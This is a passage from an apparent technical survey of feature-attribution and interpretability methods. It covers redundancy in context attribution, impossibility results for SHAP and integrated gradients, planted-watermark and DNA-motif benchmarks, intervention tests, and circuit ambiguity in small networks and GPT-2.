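Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, set out to stop repeated passages from collecting too much credit. Their method, RISE, scores each passage by

I(passage; output | all the other passages),

the average amount of information that the passage gives about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt already gives. RISE then divides each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.

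This works well for a passage that adds nothing to the others. But two passages that are exact duplicates both score zero, by a corollary in the paper, because each copy makes the other unnecessary, as genes A and B did in the earlier three-gene example. So if the only useful fact in a prompt appears in two duplicate passages, every passage scores zero.

The corollary conflicts with how Sengupta and colleagues describe the method. In their introductory example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first should get the credit while the second gets almost none. The formula cannot produce this result because it treats the two alike. Sengupta and colleagues also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged, but adding an exact copy of a passage with a positive score reduces that score to zero.

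Their measurements do not show a clear advantage over leave-one-out either. On 30 prompts for GPT-2, a small, old language model, the two methods had identical averages both for how much they split credit between overlapping passages and how well they identified passages whose removal mattered.

Sengupta and colleagues also describe how to score a group of passages together. If all the copies of a fact form one group, the group can have a positive score even when each copy scores zero. Group scoring is probably the best solution, but it requires finding the copies first.

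### How often answers survive the removal of their source

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measures how much copies of a fact matter in long documents with text, tables and charts. In one example, a survey report says that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the source, but the number also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

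Such copies are common. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the official source. In another benchmark, a passage outside the official sources could supply a required fact in 28% of questions. A language model did the annotation, and two people reviewed a sample. Their corrections suggest that the true figures are closer to a third, although this estimate rests on few questions.

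Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked the source of the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained correct.

| Model | Questions with copies | Official source masked | All known copies masked | Facts without copies, source masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
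| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the official source was masked, but not when all known copies were masked. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models. Someone who masked only the official source would wrongly conclude that these answers do not depend on the document. Some methods use such a test to decide whether a model should withhold its answer, so they could suppress correct answers that the document supports. Some answers stayed correct even when all known copies were masked, perhaps because the model guessed, had learned the fact in training, or used a copy that was not annotated.

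Yuan and colleagues distinguish three conclusions that people often confuse. Masking one location shows whether the answer depends on that location, and masking every copy of a fact shows whether it depends on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model used. If A and B both state the fact, the answer may stay the same when either is masked and change only when both are, whether the model normally uses A, B or both. Masking every copy is still a practical improvement, and many of the copies can be found automatically. Masking only those achieved 78% of the additional effect of masking every annotated copy.

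### When the model already knows the fact

If a model learned a fact during training, its weights can act as another copy, which remains when the passage is deleted from the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this effect by training three language models further on cybersecurity texts. They paired each question with six passages, three from these texts and three from texts not used in this training. They ranked the passages before and after the extra training, using ContextCite and three other methods based on leave-one-out or Shapley-style scores.

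The rankings changed substantially. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when rankings are identical. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are close to chance. Trinh and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new knowledge from other effects of the training.

Trinh and colleagues regard the change in score as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model also knows the fact. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to check the answer against its evidence. But if the score is meant to measure the effect of deleting the text, it should fall when the model no longer needs the text. They themselves distinguish what a passage's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes.

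They also used the scores to try to identify which passages came from the training texts. They assumed, roughly, that a relevant passage with a low score must contain something the model already knows. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule was unlikely to work because a low score can also mean that a passage is irrelevant or that another passage repeats it. Even correctly identifying a passage's source would not show whether the model drew on its weights or on the prompt.

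### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

Attribution scores can also mislead when nothing is redundant. Bilodeau and colleagues study methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

φ_1 + … + φ_n = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and the usual interventional form of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, have both properties.

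With a single input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − E[f(X)]. Consider two models with one input, which now has the value 1, and a baseline of 0:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x for x up to 0.5, and 2 − x for larger x

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. But raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9, so a user can't infer from a positive score that increasing the input would increase the output. Leave-one-out also gives both a score of 1, while their gradients at the input are 1 and −1. An input can also score 0 even though a small change to it would change the output. The function |2x − 1| equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its score is 0, although its slope at the input is 2.

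The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues generalises this example. A user has two hypotheses about how the output behaves when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value and the other features stay fixed. For instance, the output might rise under the first and fall under the second. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any complete and linear method,

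specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

The proof constructs two models that behave as the two hypotheses require but have the same scores:

1. Choose a model that depends only on feature j. Completeness and linearity then force its score to be f(x) − E[f(X)], as in the example with one input.
2. Within δ of the present value, make the output follow the first hypothesis.
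3. Further away, bend the function until the average output on the baseline produces some chosen score.
4. Build a second model in the same way for the second hypothesis, with the same score.

A user who decides from the scores alone must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability t for both of these models, so specificity is at most 1 − t and sensitivity is at most t.

The theorem requires a feature that varies continuously and a baseline that includes values more than δ from the current one. The class of models must also be flexible enough to contain the bent functions, and ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not hold for linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. The argument does not depend on correlation, so removing redundant features would not avoid the problem.

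The theorem does not apply to the gradient or leave-one-out, because neither is complete. At (1,1), the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for the max model and 2 for the min model, although each model's output differs from its output at (0,0) by 1. The theorem also does not apply to conditional Shapley values when features are correlated. They are complete but not linear, because they can give x2 a nonzero score in the x1 model, where a linear method would have to give it zero. Falling outside the theorem does not make these methods reliable in general, but showing where they fail requires other arguments.

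### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better than the functions in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

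SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which examine the model near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing. Both tasks involved small changes, which favoured the three local methods. Predicting the effect of a single pixel is also hard, and attributions may work better for finding an important region of an image.

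Researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a cancer trial had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. That may be true, but a value near zero cannot establish it, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

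For a precise question about the model's behaviour, a more direct approach is to run the model on many changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output cannot change too steeply. Let L be the steepest possible slope, and suppose we want to know whether the output ever moves by as much as ε within the distance δ. With n randomly chosen values of one feature, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

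1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

Five runs give a probability of about 92% when the slope is at most 1, the distance is 0.05 and the effect is 0.01. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. A similar guarantee for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, would take about 20,000 runs.

### Robust scores and useful advice

People affected by a decision often want to know what they could change to get a different one, which researchers call recourse. They might also expect similar cases to receive similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single attribution method can always provide both.

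The conflict arises, for example, when a lender offers loans of up to 10,000 euros and loans of at least 20,000 euros, but rejects every request in between. Applicants can change their request by at most 5,000 euros. Someone who asks for 14,000 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asks for 16,000 only by asking for more. If a negative score means "ask for less" and a positive score means "ask for more", the score must change sign at 15,000. A robust score changes continuously, so it must be zero at 15,000, and an applicant who asks for that amount gets no advice even though either change would work.

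Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. One way to avoid the result is to let a method return several attributions for the same case. The applicant who asks for 15,000 would then be given two options, to ask for less or to ask for more, and could choose between them.

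## Testing attribution methods on models with planted features

Knowing what an attribution score computes does not tell us how often it will mislead someone who inspects a trained network. To find out, researchers can train a network so that they already know one of the features it uses, and check whether the attribution method finds it. A planted test of this kind has three steps:

1. Add a feature to the training data that predicts the class, such as a mark in the corner of every dog photograph.
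2. Train a model, then add or remove the feature in test cases to confirm that the model's output depends on it.
3. Apply the attribution method and check whether the feature ranks near the top.

Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which the planted features are words that give away the class. They point out that researchers then know what the model relies on. Asking people to mark the important words would only show what a human reader would rely on.

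Step 2 is necessary because the planted feature is often redundant. If every dog photograph has a mark and no cat photograph does, a network may still tell them apart without using the mark, and an attribution method that gave the mark a score of zero would then be correct. A researcher who skipped step 2 would count that method as a failure and a method that highlighted the unused mark as a success.

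In step 2, the researcher should both remove the mark from dog photographs and add it to photographs of other things, where nothing else suggests a dog. Removal alone is not enough because a network that behaves like the max model would still recognise the dog, even though it also uses the mark.

### The watermark on horse photographs

The best-known shortcut found with an attribution method was accidental rather than planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns in an image and applies a linear rule to the summary. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, the two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5%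 for the Fisher vector classifier.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the model's output back towards the input, dividing it at each stage among the parts that contributed, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. The resulting heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed.

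When they then removed the tag from the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits tested the tag's effect both with and without other evidence of a horse, so they are good evidence that this classifier used the tag.

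Researchers call such shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions, and hiding the face, also an intervention, left him unable to answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut in the neural network. They had made the photographs square by repeating the border pixels, which gave many aeroplane pictures strips of blue sky. Inspecting heat maps by eye had not revealed a problem, but a program that grouped similar heat maps found a cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the padding scored highly. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. In both cases, the attribution method suggested a shortcut and an intervention confirmed it.

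A heat map without an intervention is weaker evidence. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that VGG16, another neural network, also relied on the horse watermark, but bases this on a heat map. We cannot assume that VGG16 used the watermark, because Lapuschkin and colleagues' network did not, even though its training photographs came from the same benchmark series.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

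Clark and colleagues tested whether a highlighted watermark is a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the class. The third had no watermarks. For each dataset, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights, and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the average AUROC (the same measure as AUC).

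| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-tied watermarks | Tested with unrelated watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated to class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on class-tied watermarks clearly used them, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80 on the class-tied data, so it was a useful but incomplete shortcut.

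Clark and colleagues then made two versions of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. They took the absolute value of every score and calculated

average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels.

A ratio of 1 means that the watermark area receives importance in proportion to its size. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that 12% of the pixels received 24% of the total importance. An edge filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours and doesn't use the network, served as a comparison. The table shows the average ratios for cat photographs with the watermark.

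| Method | Watermark tied to class in training | Unrelated to class | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, all the ratios for cats were between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, most strongly for the networks that had never seen one in training. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Among networks that had seen watermarks, whether the watermarks had been tied to the class explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

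Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how much a feature stands out in the test image, not on what the model has learned. They also reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The networks performed as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks.

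The baseline probably explains part of this reversal. Integrated gradients scores depend on each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero by default. Zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline in the first and close to it in the second. This is still a problem for users, since few people reading a heat map will know which colour the software treated as "absent".

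In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution did better, because it gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had been trained on data where lightness predicted the class.

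### Responding to a watermark without having learned from it

The high ratios for networks trained without watermarks may be correct. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared on most of the dogs and few of the cats, so their outputs depended on the watermark. This counts as use under the definition in the opening section, even though the networks had never learned to exploit the watermark.

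The watermark probably made photographs look more like cats to these networks, whereas for networks trained on class-tied watermarks it would have counted as evidence for a dog. AUROC was lower when the watermark was mostly on dogs than when it was equally common on cats and dogs. If the watermark had made photographs look more like dogs, AUROC should have been higher. Signed scores might have distinguished the two effects, but Clark and colleagues discarded the signs when they took absolute values.

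Averaging absolute scores over a region can also exaggerate its importance. Suppose a network uses a watermark unrelated to the class as a suppressor, learning to cancel it out. Some watermark pixels might then get large positive scores and others large negative ones, so the average absolute score would be high even though the watermark's total effect was close to zero. This may have happened in the networks trained on unrelated watermarks, whose AUROC hardly changed when the watermarks were removed.

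The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, and larger networks might behave differently. Clark and colleagues used the attribution methods with default settings. A more direct test would add the watermark to each photograph, record the change in the output and compare that change with the total score of the watermark's pixels.

The experiment still undermines the common inference that a model learned a shortcut if its heat map highlights a watermark, because the heat map would probably look much the same if the model had not learned one. Clark and colleagues apply this criticism to the horse photographs. The criticism is fair if the heat map is treated as proof, but the edited photographs are separate evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. LRP also gave different results for the two models in the horse study, but the models had different structures and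 needed different versions of LRP, so this was not a controlled comparison.

### Earlier tests with randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to address an older concern that heat maps might reflect the image more than the model. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If a heat map stays the same in either test, it cannot depend on what the original network learned.

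The gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional layer, passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heat maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The absolute scores still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately.

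Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct heat map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a heat map of an untrained network may highlight it too. They placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the object from the other. In their examples, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso when the network was trained and both objects when it was untrained.

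The methods succeeded in this planted test, which was designed to avoid redundancy. The baboon carries no information about the label, so a network that does better than chance must use the espresso. But the evidence is mainly example images, and the task tests only whether a method can find the correct half of a picture.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two other objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the randomisation test rewards any change in the heat map, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, nothing above them can, and a correct heat map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured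 the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient. The randomisation test can therefore identify a method that ignores the model, but it cannot rank the methods that pass.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

In most tests with planted features, the researcher knows which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution can reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

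They confirmed that models used the shortcut by computing a "spurious score". They added the shortcut to images that the model had not assigned to the planted class and measured how often the model switched to that class. They counted models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut and models scoring below 0.1 as normal. The next table shows how closely heat maps for images with the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

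| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it in normal models. For dogs, the gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model did not rely on the tag. This supports the findings of Clark and colleagues. It also answers part of the objection to them, because adding the tag rarely changed a normal model's decision, though it could still have changed the output by too little to switch the class. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

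In a study with 200 participants, those who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they were given. Among those who had been told, only users of a concept-based method, which tests whether a named concept affects the output, rejected the models.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for resemblance to the ideal map. They proposed training a second classifier to decide from a heat map whether the model relied on a shortcut. They trained 100 models with each shortcut and 100 without it on simple pictures of shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right for 80% of heat maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe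 and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar task, artificially perfect heat maps gave only 82%, partly because some images contain no trace of the shortcut.

Heat maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people fail to see. But the classifier learned from dozens of models that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately trained with that shortcut, and an engineer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

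### Known motifs in DNA

Researchers can test attribution methods on real genomic data where biologists already know an important feature. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control genes, and most recognise a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) trained three types of network to predict where five transcription factors bind and applied five attribution methods. For each sequence, they took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of the motif it covered.

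For the factor CTCF, all five methods did reasonably well, with a median overlap above 50%. For SP1 and TBP, all five almost always missed the motif. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overall mix of DNA letters distorted the explanations. They also reviewed 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% had used only one interpretation method, and that most reported just one to three successful examples. A few CTCF examples alone would have given a very different impression from the full test.

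Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, re-examined the five factors with their own networks and integrated gradients. They first corrected for chance, because a longer motif is easier to hit by accident. Like Kuncheva's index for gene lists, the corrected score is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. They also compared each network with a simple model that counts short DNA fragments and ignores where they occur. The last column shows how much higher the network's AUC was.

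| Factor | Overlap with motif | Expected by chance | Corrected score | Gain over fragment counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.319 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.240 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.202 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 | 0.095 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 | 0.094 |

Integrated gradients found the motif far more often than chance for the three factors where the network clearly outperformed fragment counts. For TBP and SP1, the counts alone were almost sufficient, so the motif could add little. Han and Kim conclude that the networks for these two factors did not use the motif, so attribution did not fail by missing it. The networks were accurate for all five factors, so their accuracy did not show which ones used the motif.

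For TBP and SP1, masking the positions that integrated gradients scored highest lowered the network's output more than masking random positions. The method had therefore identified some parts of the sequence that affected the network, even though they were not the motif.

The evidence that these networks ignore the motif is not conclusive, because a network can respond to a motif and still give a high output without it. The TBP network gave random DNA an average output of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for real binding sites, so it did not need the motif to give a high output. The MAX network also gave random DNA a high output, nearly the same as for real sites (0.86 and 0.87), but integrated gradients did find the motif in that network.

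Masking tests can also be misleading. The CTCF network classified a completely masked sequence as a binding site, with an output of 0.60, and masking positions in order from highest to lowest score raised the output over much of the range. Han and Kim recommend checking the output for a fully masked input before using such a test.

*MEDNA-DFM* (2026) supported an interpretation of its model by changing the DNA. The model predicts methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, and its interpretation methods pointed to the sequence GAGG and to runs of the letter A in fruit-fly DNA. Replacing GAGG lowered the share of methylated sites that the model detected from 93% to 88%, and breaking up the runs of A lowered it to 86%. The model therefore used both, but it still recognised most sites when either was disrupted, so other parts of the sequence must have been nearly sufficient. The paper also cites the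 constant accuracy on unmethylated sequences as a control, but that accuracy could not have changed because the experiment left those sequences untouched.

Planting motifs in artificial DNA gives more control. *BaGGLS* (2025) inserts the two parts of the REST motif into random sequences, in a fixed order and with fixed spacing. Because the background is random, its base composition should offer few of the clues that made the SP1 and TBP motifs unnecessary.

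### What counts as the right answer

Benchmarks also differ in where they get the correct attribution. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, most of them noise, and takes the correct scores from the rule that produced the labels. But even an accurate network may have learned a different rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines importance by intervening on the features, which makes checking the model part of the benchmark.

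*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by setting the model's weights by hand, so its behaviour is known exactly. The correct attribution scores still depend on the choice of baseline, so the test could penalise a method whose scores are correct for a different baseline, as with the two colour encodings in the watermark experiment.

Decoys can partly test a ranking when the relevant features are not all known. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* adds one artificial genetic variant for every real one. The decoys are unrelated to the trait, so the number near the top of the ranking indicates how many unrelated real variants are there too. If the top of the list contains 80 real variants and 10 decoys, about 10 of the 80 are probably unrelated to the trait, and the estimated precision is 70/80, or 88%. This precision measures whether the variants are associated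 with the trait, not whether the attribution is correct. If a network has overfitted and uses a decoy, a correct attribution method should give that decoy a high score.

Methods may also be better at finding features that are present than at explaining the effect of their absence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. SHAP scored features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. It identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but 0.52, close to guessing, when the edit removed something. Similarly, in the experiment with cats and dogs, a missing watermark was evidence for a cat, but the area where it would have been received little more than average importance.

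## Establishing use by intervening on inputs and internal parts

In the experiments with planted features, researchers checked whether a network used a watermark by adding or removing it. We can test any input this way, with or without an attribution method: change it, run the model again and compare the outputs. If nothing else changed and the output is different, the model uses that input, at least for that change in that case. (If the model's outputs are partly random, several runs on the unchanged input show how much they vary anyway.)

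If changing an input leaves the output the same, the model may still use that input, because another input may be enough to produce the same output, as in the max model at (1,1).

Changing inputs only in groups would not be enough either. If a model outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, flipping either input changes the output, but flipping both does not. When a joint change does alter the output, some members of the group may have contributed nothing. To test one member, we can compare the output when the whole group changes with the output when all the other members change. For the max model, changing only the kitchen reading leaves the output at 1, but changing both readings lowers it to 0, so the hall reading makes a difference.

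### A procedure for testing inputs

1. State the question and the range of inputs it covers. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that users should define the task concretely.
2. Choose the candidate inputs, including likely substitutes such as correlated features or other copies of the same fact. Attribution scores can suggest candidates.
3. Replace each candidate alone and record the change in output.
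4. Replace candidates in pairs and larger groups. If a group has an effect, restore its members one at a time to find out which of them matter.
5. Repeat the test with random groups of the same size, and with replacements that look normal but carry different content.
6. Repeat the test on many cases, and report the replacement values and the groups tested.

The two controls in step 5 rule out different errors. Replacing any 100 pixels might change a classifier's output, and replacing random groups of 100 pixels would reveal this. A content-matched replacement tests whether the output depends on the information in an input or only on having something normal in its place. For example, a sentence that gives a drug's dose could be replaced with the same sentence giving a different dose.

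The main difficulty is the number of groups to test. With n inputs there are 2^n subsets, so 12 inputs have 4,096 and 30 have more than a billion, even with only one replacement value for each input. Testing only groups of up to three among 100 inputs takes 166,750 runs, but would miss the use of a fact that appears in four places. Knowing which inputs are redundant helps more. If 50 inputs form 10 groups of interchangeable inputs, changing each group as a unit leaves 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. A single change in output is enough to prove use, but a finding that an input has no effect holds only for the groups and values tested.

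### Combinations the model never met

Replacing one of two correlated inputs creates a combination that may not occur in the training data. Suppose a lender's model receives an applicant's age and length of credit history. If we change the age from 55 to 20 but leave the credit history at 30 years, the applicant is impossible. Training did not constrain the model's output for such cases, so the output may depend on accidents of how the model extrapolates. Critics argue that this output therefore reveals little about how the model treats real people.

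But combinations absent from the training data can appear later. The networks trained on class-tied watermarks, for example, did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated the class. Pasting the watermark onto cat images before deployment would have revealed this risk, even if no cat image in the training data had one.

The objection is therefore convincing for combinations that cannot occur, but not for those merely missing from the data. An analyst can report the two kinds separately. A lender can ignore a credit history longer than the applicant's life, but not a short history at age 55, since the applicant may have recently moved from another country.

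Testing only combinations that occur in the data avoids the objection, but the test may then be unable to separate redundant features. In the earlier three-gene example, A and B are either both 2 or both below 2. Within these combinations, an experimenter can switch either gene between 0 and 1, but this does not change the risk of disease. The risk changes only when both genes move to or from 2 together, so the test cannot show whether an accurate model uses A, B or both.

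### Retraining without a feature

Another common test removes a feature from the data, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls. The new model never receives the feature, so there are no artificial combinations. But the test measures whether other features can replace it, not whether the original model used it. In the notation of the opening section, retraining estimates

R(all features except j) − R(all features),

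and neither term involves the original model. For each barometer the difference is zero, whichever reading the program uses. Without the hall reading, a retrained program would learn to use the kitchen one and forecast just as well, but the original program would still fail if the hall barometer broke. TIE* uses the same kind of test to find alternative gene signatures, which is a question about the data.

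Retraining without a feature can sometimes show that the original model used it. If the original ignored feature j, then a model without j could match its accuracy. So if no model without j can do so, the original must use j. In practice, retraining may not find the best possible model, so a small fall in accuracy could come from an unlucky training run. If accuracy does not fall, the original may or may not have used j.

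### Counting every circuit in a small network

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. Each neuron in a network calculates a number, its activation, and an experimenter can overwrite that number while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Much of this work involves searching for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The parts of a network can also be redundant, so a circuit may not reveal how the model actually reaches its answer.

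Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it on XOR, the function that is 1 exactly when two inputs differ. They then ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

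Méloux and colleagues then asked what each circuit computes. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. For each neuron in a circuit, the researchers listed the logical steps consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

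The ambiguity remained when Méloux and colleagues started from the algorithm. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched a network for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 minimal matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

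As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even with the densest circuits left out of the search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal match between an algorithm and the neurons. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

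The count of 85 may overstate the ambiguity, because the circuits did not have to be minimal. Some may be a smaller perfect circuit plus unneeded neurons. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one in their experiments.

### Separate circuits and backup components in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right name is Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test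 sentence.

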